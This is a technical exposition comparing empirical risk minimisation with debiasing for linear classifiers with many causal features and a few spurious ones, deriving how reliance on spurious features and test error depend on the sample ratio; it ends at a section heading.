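# Empirical Risk Minimisation versus Debiasing in High-Dimensional Linear Models with a Few Spurious Features: Finite-Sample Behaviour

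## The setting: many causal features, a few spurious ones, and a shifted test

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method for fitting a statistical model, chooses the model in a given family with the lowest average loss on the training sample. It works well when later data come from the same source as the training data, but it can fail when an input that tracks the label in training stops doing so afterwards. Such an input is called a spurious feature, and debiasing means any procedure meant to reduce a model's reliance on it. The simplest setting for an exact comparison of ERM with debiasing is a linear classifier with many weak causal features and a few strong spurious ones.

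One example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. The bird's shape determines the label in both sets, but it consists of many small cues, while the background is one coarse difference. A classifier that used only the background would be right on about 95% of the training images and half of the test images, and it would misclassify every waterbird on land.

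### Features, groups and shifts

Let each example have d causal features x, k spurious features s and a label y equal to +1 or −1. A linear classifier computes a score f = w·x + v·s and predicts the sign of the score. The training loss penalises scores that disagree with the label. The literature often uses the squared loss (y − f)² or the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)), which shrinks towards zero as the score grows in the direction of the correct label. ERM picks the weights w and v that minimise the average loss over n training examples, without using information about groups or where an example came from.

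A causal feature (also called "core", "invariant" or "robust" in many papers) has the same relation to the label in training and at test. A spurious feature correlates with the label in training, but at test the correlation may vanish or reverse. Training data alone is not enough to tell the two apart. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) define both kinds relative to an ideal distribution that contains every combination of label and circumstance in equal shares, including cows in deserts and camels in green pastures. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) instead define invariant features as those used by the classifier with the best worst-case performance across all admissible test distributions. Under either definition, whether a feature is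 spurious depends on which test distributions matter.

A difference between the training and test distributions is called distribution shift. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) separates subpopulation shift, in which the label frequencies change, from mechanism shift, in which the inputs change for a given label. The shifts of interest here are mechanism shifts that affect only the spurious features.

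The majority groups contain the training examples on which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the minority groups contain the rest. With two labels and two backgrounds there are four groups, and the worst-group error is the highest error rate among them. It can far exceed the average error. For example, the background-only bird classifier has an average training error of 5% and a worst-group error of 100%.

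How much accuracy a model loses by relying on a spurious feature depends on the test. The Waterbirds test set removes the correlation between the feature and the label, while a reversed test is harsher because it keeps the correlation's strength and flips its sign. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reversed test in which a colour agrees with the label with probability p in training and 1 − p at test. At p = 0.98, the test accuracy of ERM fell to 14%, while a predictor restricted to shape stayed near 85%. Nagarajan and colleagues go further in one of their experiments, where the colour disagrees with the label on every test example, however weak the correlation was in training.

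### Model A: the causal features set the label

In the first of two data models, the causal features are d independent standard Gaussian variables. A fixed weight vector w∗ of length 1 gives each example a true score g = w∗·x. The label is g itself in regression and the sign of g in classification. The spurious feature is a noisy, rescaled copy of the true score:

s = B(ρg + √(1 − ρ²) z)

Here z is independent standard Gaussian noise, B is the standard deviation of s, and ρ is the correlation between s and g in training. The sign of s matches the sign of g with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, so ρ = 0.9 puts about 86% of the examples in the majority groups. In the test data the correlation changes to ρ′, and a reversed test has ρ′ = −ρ. With k spurious features, each has its own scale, correlation and noise.

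The weight v on the spurious feature is a poor measure of how much the classifier depends on it, because a small weight on a large feature can dominate the score. The reliance u = vB corrects for this. It also appears in the exact error of the classifier. The score f and the true score g are jointly Gaussian, so the probability that their signs differ is arccos(r)/π, where r is their correlation:

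r = (w·w∗ + uρ′) / √(‖w‖² + 2uρ′ w·w∗ + u²)

Suppose the causal weights are correct, w = w∗, and the reliance is u = 1. With ρ = 0.9, the classifier errs on 7% of examples from the training distribution, 25% when the correlation vanishes, and 43% when it reverses. With u = 0, it makes no errors in any of these cases.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse a closely related model. Their label also depends only on the causal part, with true weights of length 1, and on label noise, but their spurious part has as many coordinates as the causal part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace an example's causal part with an independent draw, keep its spurious part, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. In model A, this covariance equals uρ.

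### Model B: the label generates the features

The second model, from *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022), reverses the order and draws the label before the features. A fair coin determines the label y. Here x denotes the full input vector, with causal and spurious parts together. Given y, it is Gaussian with mean yμ_c + yθμ_s and covariance σ²I, where μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular. The number θ, between −1 and 1, sets the strength and sign of the spurious correlation and is the only thing that changes between training and test. Spherical noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so we can rotate the axes until μ_s lies along a single coordinate, which gives k = 1. Wald and colleagues write d for the total number of coordinates, which differs by one from the d used here and hardly matters when d is large.

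A linear classifier with weights w has error

Q( (w·μ_c + θ w·μ_s) / (σ‖w‖) ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The robust error is the maximum over θ in [−1, 1]. If w·μ_s is at least as large as a positive w·μ_c, some θ brings the error to one half, which is no better than guessing.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, use a variant of Model B that adds a discrete background. This background is a hidden attribute a, which equals y in the majority groups and −y in the minority groups. The causal coordinate has mean y, the spurious coordinate has mean a, and many other coordinates contain only noise. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, use the same variant but multiply the spurious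 coordinate by a scale factor, set to 5 in their simulations, and let a agree with y on 90% of training examples and 50% of test examples.

In model A, the spurious feature contains no information about the label beyond what the causal features contain. In model B, the noise in each coordinate is independent, so the spurious coordinate improves prediction on the training distribution even for someone who knows the causal direction exactly.

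### Why it matters that the spurious features are few

A spurious signal in one coordinate is easy to estimate, but the causal signal is spread over d coordinates, and a learner has to estimate each of them from the same n examples. For example, in model A with label g, a simple rule estimates each weight by averaging the product of the label and the feature over the sample. For causal feature j, this average has mean w∗_j and variance (1 + w∗_j²)/n. Since w∗ has length 1, a typical weight is about 1/√d, while its sampling error is about 1/√n. With the sample ratio γ = n/d, the ratio of signal to error in a single causal coordinate is therefore about √γ. The squared error summed over all causal coordinates is (d + 1)/n, or close to 1/γ, compared with a squared length of 1 for w∗ itself.

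For the spurious feature, measured in units of its standard deviation, the same average has mean ρ and variance (1 + ρ²)/n, neither of which depends on d. With n = 1,000, d = 4,000 and ρ = 0.9, a typical causal weight is 0.016 with a sampling error of 0.032, and the estimated causal direction is roughly 63 degrees from the true one. The spurious average is 0.9 with a sampling error of 0.043. Doubling d makes only the causal estimate worse.

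Unlike averaging, ERM accounts for the overlap between s and x, but it has to estimate that overlap from the sample, across d coordinates. If the spurious signal were also spread over d coordinates, it would have the same sampling error as the causal signal, and the asymmetry between them would largely disappear.

### Interpolation, minimum norm and maximum margin

Once the number of weights exceeds n, the training data no longer determine the classifier. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly or, in classification, putting every example on the correct side of the decision boundary with a positive margin. Wald and colleagues define the second version as y(w·x)/‖w‖ > m√(σ²d) for some m > 0 and every training example. The factor √(σ²d) is roughly the length of an input, so the normalised margin m stays comparable as d grows.

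Infinitely many weight vectors may interpolate the training data, so the outcome depends on which one the training procedure selects. For the squared loss, gradient descent started at zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, the shortest weight vector that fits the data, as Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) recall in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Every gradient step adds a combination of training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs, and the only interpolating vector in that span is also the shortest. When d is much larger than n, this vector also classifies the training set correctly with high probability, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out, because it reproduces each label of +1 or −1.

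The logistic loss behaves differently. If some linear classifier separates the training data, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further, so no finite minimiser exists. The norm of the weights diverges under gradient descent and only their direction can settle, a contrast with regression that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. The limiting direction is that of the max-margin classifier, whose closest training point lies as far from the boundary as possible. Rescale a separating weight vector so that its smallest value of y(w·x) is 1. The closest point then lies at distance 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, and maximising that distance amounts to solving

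minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

So the max-margin classifier is the classification counterpart of the minimum-norm solution.

Soudry and colleagues prove the convergence for any linearly separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. After t steps the weights equal ŵ log t plus a remainder that grows far more slowly, where ŵ solves the problem above. Because the loss has an exponential tail, each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−y(w·x)) as the weights grow, and the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, come to outweigh all the others. Later steps therefore add almost only positive multiples of the support vectors. A weight vector that is a non-negative combination of its own support vectors satisfies the optimality conditions of the max-margin problem, so the limit must solve it.

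Convergence is slow. For almost every dataset, the distance to the limiting direction shrinks like 1/log t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps, while the loss falls like 1/t. A classifier trained for a practical length of time may therefore still be some distance from the limit. The result is also specific to plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive methods such as Adam lead to a different classifier. However, logistic regression with a squared-norm penalty also approaches the max-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. The max-margin classifier is thus the natural interpretation of unregularised ERM with logistic loss on separable data.

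A preference for weight vectors with small norm does not by itself produce reliance on spurious features. Nagarajan and colleagues give a four-point example with one causal coordinate equal to y and one spurious coordinate equal to plus or minus a constant. If all four combinations occur in training, the max-margin classifier puts zero weight on the spurious coordinate, however rare the minority points are. Reliance on the spurious coordinate requires a further condition, such as a causal signal too noisy to separate the data without many other coordinates. It also depends on scale, because a reliance of u on a feature with standard deviation B needs a weight of only u/B, so using a large spurious feature adds little to the norm.

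### Two meanings of debiasing

In machine learning, debiasing means reducing a model's reliance on spurious correlations. Some procedures remove the directions in which the spurious features lie, while others rebalance the groups, compare training environments, or try to infer the bias from the data. Some also use ERM or include it as a special case. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, select a subset of as little as 10% of the training data and then run ordinary ERM on it. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) combines the losses from two kinds of batches with different amounts of spurious correlation, and its framework includes ERM, reweighting and resampling as special cases. The useful comparison is therefore between a debiasing procedure and ERM on the full, unweighted sample.

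Statisticians use the same word for something else. A penalty on the weights pulls the estimates away from their true values, and this distortion is the "bias" in question. *De-biasing convex regularized estimators and interval estimation in linear models* (2019) describes it for ridge regression, whose squared-norm penalty shrinks estimates towards zero, and for the lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights. The debiased lasso in *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Regression* (2013) adds a correction to the lasso estimate θ̂:

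θ̂ᵘ = θ̂ + (1/n) M Xᵀ(Y − Xθ̂)

Here X and Y hold the training inputs and responses, and the matrix M approximates the inverse of the features' covariance. Each corrected coefficient is approximately Gaussian around its true value, so we can compute a confidence interval and a p-value for it. *Debiased Estimators in High-Dimensional Regression* (2026) derives both step by step.

This correction brings an estimated coefficient closer to its true value under the training distribution. In model B, where the spurious coordinate helps predict the training labels, even a perfect correction would leave its coefficient non-zero. In model A with label g, the true coefficient on s is zero, and an accurate interval could in principle show that. But the guarantee for the debiased lasso requires the number of non-zero coefficients to be small compared with √n/log p, where p is the total number of features.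 A causal signal spread over d coordinates violates that condition unless n is very large.

Debiasing in the machine-learning sense can increase test error even with unlimited data. Take model B with ‖μ_c‖ = 2σ and ‖μ_s‖ = 1.5σ. The classifier w = μ_c + μ_s, which is optimal for training data with θ = 1, misclassifies 0.6% of examples at θ = 1, 5.5% at θ = 0 and 24% at θ = −1. The debiased classifier w = μ_c misclassifies 2.3% at every θ, so it has the lower error only when θ at test time is below about 0.44. With finite data, neither direction is known exactly, and a debiasing procedure may discard examples or misidentify what it should remove. The problem is therefore to determine for which n, d, k and test shift debiasing gives a lower error than ERM.

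## Which reliance on spurious features unlimited data would remove

In model B, the spurious feature adds information about the label, so ERM uses it no matter how many examples it has. In model A, the feature adds no information, and ERM uses it only because n examples are too few to estimate the causal weights well.

### Model A: more data removes the reliance

With label noise, the regression form of model A is y = g + ε, where ε has mean zero and does not depend on the inputs. Least squares minimises the average of (y − w·x − v·s)². With unlimited data, the minimum of this average is the variance of ε. The true weights w = w∗, v = 0 reach it, and they are the only weights that do so when |ρ| < 1. ERM therefore gives s zero weight in the limit, even at ρ = 0.99.

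With finite data, the estimate differs from the truth only through the label noise. Let each row of the matrix Z hold the causal and spurious features of one training example, let Y hold the labels, and let θ∗ = (w∗, 0) be the true weights. If ZᵀZ is invertible, which requires at least as many examples as weights, the least-squares solution is

θ̂ = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀY = θ∗ + (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀε.

The entry of θ∗ for the spurious feature s is zero, and the last term averages to zero over the label noise. The expected weight on s is therefore exactly zero once n reaches d + k. If there is also no label noise, the estimate equals θ∗.

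Bombari and Mondelli prove a version of this result (Proposition 4.1). They measure reliance by a covariance, which averages to zero over the label noise whenever ZᵀZ is invertible. Their model has 2d coordinates, so ZᵀZ is invertible with probability one when n ≥ 2d.

A single training set can still produce some reliance by chance. To bound it, Bombari and Mondelli assume Gaussian inputs, an input covariance matrix with eigenvalues between two positive constants, and a sample size n that grows faster than d. The covariance that measures reliance is then at most of order log d/√d, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−c log² d) for some constant c, and their proof gives the smaller order log d/√n. They write this covariance as a weighted sum of the label-noise terms, with coefficients that are small because the smallest eigenvalue of ZᵀZ grows in proportion to n. When n barely exceeds 2d, that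 eigenvalue can be close to zero, and label noise can produce large spurious weights of either sign.

These results apply to least squares without a penalty. Adding a ridge penalty breaks the decomposition and generally makes the expected reliance non-zero.

For classification with y = sign(g), the difference between the label and a linear score depends on x, so it does not behave like independent noise. With Gaussian inputs, the best least-squares weights are still √(2/π)·w∗ on x and zero on s, which predicts every label correctly. In a finite sample with n ≥ d + 1 and one spurious feature, the weight on s is equally likely to be positive or negative. This is because reversing the sign of the noise z in every training example produces an equally likely training set with the same labels, which depend only on x, but reverses the sign of the weight on s. With fewer examples than weights, this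 symmetry fails because the minimum-norm solution depends on how s overlaps with x and on the scale of s.

The literature does not always distinguish this case from the one where reliance persists. In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué states a theorem that ERM will use spurious features unless the training distribution contains no spurious correlation. The proof relies on the claim that using such a feature lowers the training risk. In model A, s predicts the label on its own, but adding it to a predictor that already uses x does not lower the risk.

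### Model B: the reliance remains

In model B, the two classes are Gaussian clouds with the same spherical spread, centred at μ_c + θμ_s and −(μ_c + θμ_s). For two such classes of equal size, the best linear direction is the difference of the class means, a standard result that also appears in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). The best classifier for the training distribution is therefore w = μ_c + θμ_s, up to scale, which includes the spurious part whenever θ ≠ 0. Least squares and logistic regression both converge to this direction as n grows.

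Let θ′ be the value of θ at test time. For any w, the product y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·μ_c + θ′ w·μ_s and standard deviation σ‖w‖, and the error formula for model B is the probability that this product is negative. Since μ_c and μ_s are perpendicular, substituting w = μ_c + θμ_s into that formula gives

Q( (‖μ_c‖² + θθ′‖μ_s‖²) / (σ√(‖μ_c‖² + θ²‖μ_s‖²)) ).

The sample size does not appear in this expression. For a worked example, set ‖μ_c‖² = ‖μ_s‖² = 4, σ = 1 and θ = 0.9. On the training distribution, the argument of Q is 7.24/2.69 = 2.69. On the reversed test it is 0.76/2.69 = 0.28. Calculating the other cases in the same way gives these error rates:

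| Classifier | Training distribution (θ′ = 0.9) | No correlation (θ′ = 0) | Reversed test (θ′ = −0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-optimal, μ_c + 0.9μ_s | 0.4% | 6.9% | 39% |
| Causal part only, μ_c | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Spurious part only, μ_s | 3.6% | 50% | 96% |

ERM with unlimited data makes about one sixth as many errors as the causal-only classifier on the training distribution and about 17 times as many on the reversed test. In model A, debiasing with unlimited data does not reduce accuracy on the training distribution, because the causal-only classifier is also the training-optimal one.

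The damage also depends on how noisy the causal part is. Raising ‖μ_c‖² from 4 to 16 reduces the training-optimal classifier's error on the reversed test from 39% to 0.2%. That error is above 50% if θ‖μ_s‖ exceeds ‖μ_c‖.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, draw a similar distinction for a broader class of models. They compare ERM with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a debiasing method that seeks a representation of the inputs for which one classifier is optimal in every training environment. Under covariate shift, as in model A, the distribution of the inputs changes but the label's dependence on the full input does not. ERM and IRM then converge to the same solution and need similar numbers of samples. ERM remains biased even with infinite data when the label causes the spurious feature, as in model B, or when a hidden common cause links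 the two.

The same paper tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colours correlate with the label. In the three versions where the label or a hidden common cause influenced the colour, ERM performed poorly at every data size and IRM did much better. In the covariate-shift version, neither method was clearly better. A learning curve on a shifted test set can therefore help distinguish these cases, because if the spurious feature carries extra information about the label, more data from the same source cannot reduce ERM's error to the level of a model that uses only causal features.

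Some definitions cover only that kind of spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that carries information about the label beyond the core features in training but none in deployment. The spurious feature in model A does not qualify, although ERM may rely on it in a finite sample. The one in model B qualifies only if the correlation vanishes at test time, because a reversed correlation is still informative.

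### From correlation to failure in a minimal model

Even when a spurious feature carries extra information, its correlation with the label y in training may not change the classifier's decisions, and a change in those decisions may not cause failure at test time. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these two effects using one causal feature x and one spurious feature s, each equal to +1 or −1. The average of s·y is ρ_train in training and ρ_test at test time. The training data may come from several sources with different correlations, but only the average of those correlations matters.

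In the deterministic version, x always equals the label. Li's first theorem covers logistic regression with any positive ridge penalty, fitted to the full training distribution, when 0 < ρ_train < 1. The spurious weight is then positive but smaller than the causal weight, so the classifier makes no errors on any test distribution in the model.

The proof replaces the two weights, w on x and v on the spurious feature, by their sum and their difference. The sum is the score's size when the features agree, and the difference is the margin in favour of x when they disagree. The training objective then splits into two convex problems, one for the sum and one for the difference, whose logistic losses are multiplied by the factors (1 + ρ_train)/2 and (1 − ρ_train)/2 respectively. Both minimisers are positive, and the sum is larger because its loss has the larger factor. The spurious weight is half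 the gap between them, so it is also positive. Because the difference is positive, the classifier follows x whenever the features disagree, so a reversed correlation lowers the average margin, w + ρ_test·v, without causing any mistakes.

In the noisy version, x agrees with the label with probability (1 + c)/2, independently of whether s does. Li's second theorem shows that when ρ_train > c, again with any positive ridge penalty, the causal weight is smaller than the spurious weight and the classifier predicts s on all four possible inputs. The switch occurs at ρ_train = c because the slope of the training objective is (ρ_train − c)/4 when the difference between the two weights is zero. Below that threshold, the classifier predicts x whenever the features disagree, even though s still carries extra information about the label. The transition is abrupt because the features are binary. In model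 B, where the features are continuous, any non-zero θ changes some decisions.

After the switch, the test error is (1 − ρ_test)/2, which is (c − ρ_test)/2 higher than the causal rule's. The classifier is worse than the causal rule only if ρ_test < c, and worse than guessing only if ρ_test < 0.

Li simulated the noisy version with c = 0.55 and ρ_train = 0.80, so that x agrees with the label on 77.5% of training examples and s on 90%. The simulation used 15 sample sizes between 20 and 600 and repeated each 1,400 times. Li evaluated the same classifiers on two test distributions, one with ρ_test = −0.30 and one with ρ_test = 0.70. Once the classifier has switched to s, the theorem implies an error of 65% on the first and 15% on the second, compared with 22.5% for the causal rule. As n grew, the mean error rose above chance at ρ_test = −0.30 but stayed below the causal rule's error at ρ_test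 = 0.70.

Here more data makes the reliance more certain. Li also considers a learner that picks whichever of the two rules, "predict x" or "predict s", has the lower training error. If Δ = ρ_train − c is positive, this learner picks "predict s" with probability at least 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8). At the simulated values, this lower bound is 54% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 600. In model A, more data has the opposite effect.

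Li acknowledges that the simulation tests the theorems and is not evidence about real datasets. The model also has only one causal feature, so it leaves out the difficulty of estimating d weak ones.

### A test for telling the cases apart

A failure caused by spurious features is a finite-sample one if the causal features alone determine the label and the model can represent the rule that connects them. This also holds when the label is noisy, as long as someone who knew all the causal features exactly could not predict the label better by also seeing the spurious ones.

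When people assign labels by looking at the input, spurious features often add no information about the label once the causal features are known. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that the causal features are fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, except when an image is so blurred that the annotator relies on the background. A speaker in the closing dialogue of *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) adds the condition that the annotation process should be nearly deterministic and the same in all environments. If the label is instead a diagnosis from a later laboratory test, the X-ray may not fully determine it, and a mark that identifies the hospital could then improve the prediction.

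Unlimited data may not remove reliance on a spurious feature if the model cannot represent the causal rule. Suppose the label is x² − 1 for one standard Gaussian causal feature x, and the spurious feature s equals the label plus independent noise of variance 2. The causal feature determines the label, but x and the label are uncorrelated, so the best linear predictor gives x a weight of zero and s a weight of one half. More data does not remove the weight on s, but adding x² as a feature does. Similarly, a linear classifier trained on the outputs of a fixed neural network can use only the information the network preserves. If the network loses part of a bird's shape, the background can carry extra information about the label even though the original photograph determines it.

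Zero training error may also leave the spurious weight undetermined. Ahuja and colleagues show this with a variant of the four-point example from Nagarajan and colleagues. In this variant, every linear classifier whose causal weight exceeds the absolute value of its spurious weight makes no training errors, and adding training environments rules out none of these classifiers. They all remain correct as long as the spurious feature keeps its two training values, but any with a non-zero spurious weight can fail if that feature takes a more extreme value at test. This ambiguity does not arise in Model A because its true scores come arbitrarily close to zero, where even a small weight on s changes some predictions.

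ERM also fails in practice when the causal features are fully informative. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that many earlier explanations of ERM's reliance on spurious features assume causal features that only partly predict the label, and so do not explain errors on datasets like Waterbirds. In their experiment with the fully reversed colour, a max-margin classifier had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with enough random features of each image to separate the training classes linearly without colour. Its test accuracy still fell steadily as the training correlation between colour and label rose from none to perfect.

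## How the sample ratio sets the error of ERM

Without label noise, least squares in model A gives a single spurious feature no weight once n reaches d + 1. With fewer examples, the minimum-norm solution generally gives it some weight, which depends on the sample ratio γ = n/d. If the spurious feature has a large scale B, ERM does worse than guessing on the reversed test until n exceeds ρ²d, which is 3,240 examples when d = 4,000 and ρ = 0.9. This threshold comes from a large-d calculation rather than a published theorem, but the calculation uses published results, and other authors' formulas give the same reliance u.

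### The cheapest way to fit the data

Take one spurious feature and let the label be the true score g. Hold the reliance u fixed for now. The spurious feature then contributes u(ρg + √(1 − ρ²) z) to the score, and the causal weights have to supply the rest on every training example:

w·x = (1 − ρu) g − u√(1 − ρ²) z

The first term is a shrunken copy of the true score. The second cancels the noise z that the spurious feature adds. Minimum-norm least squares gives the shortest w that does both, and each term adds to the squared length of w.

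The shortest solution that reproduces g has a smaller squared length than w∗, whose squared length is 1. Any part of w∗ perpendicular to all n training inputs has no effect on the fit, so the shortest solution is the projection of w∗ onto the span of the inputs. That span is a random n-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, so by symmetry the projection retains a fraction n/d = γ of the squared length on average.

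Cancelling z is different because no fixed set of causal weights generates it, so the weights have to match n arbitrary numbers. When n is much smaller than d, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and each has squared length of about d. Matching one number of variance 1 then takes weights with squared length of about 1/d, and matching n of them takes about n/d = γ. As n approaches d, the inputs become nearly linearly dependent and the required weights grow. For Gaussian features, the average squared length of the weights is exactly n/(d − n − 1), which is close to γ/(1 − γ) when d is large.

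Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give both costs in one formula. For true weights of squared length r² and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared norm of the minimum-norm solution converges to r²γ + σ²γ/(1 − γ) when n < d. They assume independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and slightly more than four finite moments, so the features need not be Gaussian. Here r is 1 − ρu, and u²(1 − ρ²) takes the place of σ². The weight on the spurious feature itself adds v² = u²/B², which gives a total cost of

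C(u) = (1 − ρu)²γ + u²(1 − ρ²)γ/(1 − γ) + u²/B².

A cross term between g and z averages to zero and shrinks like 1/√d.

For example, let ρ = 0.9 and let B be very large. At γ = 0.5, ignoring the spurious feature costs 0.50, while a reliance of 0.76 costs only 0.16. At γ = 0.9, ignoring it costs 0.90 and the same reliance of 0.76 costs 1.07, because cancelling z has become nine times as expensive. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives the best u for any γ:

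u = ρ(1 − γ) / (1 − ρ²γ + (1 − γ)/(γB²))

For large B, this becomes

u = ρ(1 − γ)/(1 − ρ²γ).

The reliance on s starts near ρ, the weight s has in the best predictor based on s alone, and falls to zero as n approaches d.

### The error on each test distribution

The error formula for model A also needs w·w∗ and ‖w‖². The part of w that cancels z has no average overlap with w∗, so w·w∗ = (1 − ρu)γ. For large B, both quantities equal γ(1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²γ). On the reversed test, the covariance between the classifier's score and the true score is therefore

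w·w∗ − ρu = (γ − ρ²)/(1 − ρ²γ).

This is positive only if γ > ρ², so ERM beats chance on the reversed test only when n > ρ²d. The threshold is lower for a milder reversal. If the test correlation is −c, ERM beats chance once γ exceeds ρc/(1 − ρ² + ρc). For ρ = 0.9, this threshold is 0.70 at c = 0.5 and 0.32 at c = 0.1. If the test correlation is zero, ERM beats chance at every γ, though only slightly when γ is small.

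The table gives the share of examples on which the score has the wrong sign, for ρ = 0.9 and large B.

| γ = n/d | Reliance u | Training distribution | No correlation | Reversed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 15% | 49% | 84% |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| 0.81 | 0.50 | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 16% | 24% | 31% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 7% | 7% | 8% |

By comparison, a classifier fitted without the spurious feature misclassifies 40%, 25% and 10% of examples at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, regardless of the test correlation.

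The error on the training distribution changes little between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and rises slightly at first. The squared error on that distribution rises from 0.19 at very small γ to 0.31 near γ = 0.77 and drops below 0.19 again only above γ = 0.945. When u is close to ρ, the causal weights fit a residual in which the true score contributes a variance of 0.036 and the noise z contributes 0.154. Hastie and colleagues show that minimum-norm interpolation predicts worse than a constant zero whenever the signal is no stronger than the noise, so fitting this residual initially increases the squared error. Someone who checked only a validation set from the training distribution would conclude that collecting more data did not help, even while the error on the reversed test fell from 84% to 31%.

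### Checking the formula for u

An exact expression for the spurious weight exists for any particular training set. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, derive it for minimum-norm regression with n < d. If the rows of X are the causal features of the training examples, and S and Y hold their spurious features and labels, then

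v = Sᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹S).

For model A's spurious feature, the two costs above give a numerator of about Bργ and a second denominator term of about B²(ρ²γ + (1 − ρ²)γ/(1 − γ)). Multiplying v by B gives the formula for u, including its dependence on scale.

In Khani and Liang's own model, the spurious feature is a linear function of the causal features, with no noise of its own. Replacing z in model A with another linear function of x lowers the penalty for cancelling the spurious feature from γ/(1 − γ) to γ. For large B, the reliance then stays at ρ up to n = d and beyond. It stays there beyond n = d because the causal weights can offset a change in the spurious weight without altering any prediction on the training distribution. More data reduces reliance in model A only because the spurious feature contains noise, and the penalty for cancelling that noise becomes large as n approaches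 d.

A second check treats interpolation as a form of regularisation. Han and Xu (2023), in *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators*, show that the minimum-norm solution behaves like a ridge estimate in a simpler problem with Gaussian noise. The strength of this implicit penalty, τ, solves

γ = (1/d) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and tr adds up the diagonal entries. In model A, nearly all the eigenvalues of Σ equal 1, so γ = 1/(1 + τ) and τ = (1 − γ)/γ. The average weight vector is (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σθ∗, where θ∗ contains w∗ and a zero for the spurious feature. Working out its last entry and multiplying by B again gives the same u.

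For Gaussian inputs, Han and Xu show that a suitably smooth function of the weights, such as a single weight, differs from its predicted average by more than ε with probability at most Cd·exp(−dε⁴/C), where the constant C depends on the setting. Their theorem requires some label noise, a sample ratio bounded away from 1 and bounded eigenvalues, so it covers any fixed B but not the limit of infinite B. Bombari and Mondelli prove a bound of the same form for their covariance measure of reliance when the ridge penalty is positive. For one spurious coordinate and n < d, their formula gives a covariance of uρ, with the same u, as the penalty goes to zero.

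The large-d approximations are accurate at a few hundred features. At d = 300 and n = 270, the weights needed to cancel z have an exact average squared norm of 9.3, compared with 9 in the limit, which lowers the large-B reliance from 0.33 to 0.32. Hastie and colleagues plot simulated errors for n = 200 next to their limiting curves. Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues do the same for d = 300 in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning* (2022) and find that the limits predict the simulated errors well. These simulations test the minimum-norm calculation but do not include a separate strong spurious feature.

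### When the spurious feature is not so large

When γB² is much smaller than 1, the term u²/B² dominates the objective and the reliance is about ργB². ERM then relies little on the spurious feature, but it has also learned little of the causal signal.

As n grows, the other two costs grow and u²/B² does not, so the reliance rises. It later falls because cancelling z becomes too expensive. The peak is at

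γ = 1/(1 + B√(1 − ρ²)).

For ρ = 0.9, this is γ = 0.70 when B = 1, with a peak reliance of 0.31. It is γ = 0.43 when B = 3, with a peak reliance of 0.64, and γ = 0.19 when B = 10, with a peak reliance of 0.82.

At B = 3, the error on the reversed test also rises from 67% at γ = 0.01 to 78% at γ = 0.1, then falls to 74% at γ = 0.43. More data would therefore appear to make ERM less robust on a learning curve that covers only very small samples, but more robust on one that starts at γ = 0.2.

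The threshold for beating chance depends much less on scale. With B included, the condition becomes

γ > (B²ρ² − 1)/(B² − 1) if B > 1/ρ,

and ERM always beats chance if B is at most 1/ρ. For ρ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.75 at B = 2, 0.79 at B = 3 and 0.81 at B = 10. A feature only twice as large as a causal feature therefore requires nearly as many examples as an arbitrarily large one.

### Several spurious features act as one stronger feature

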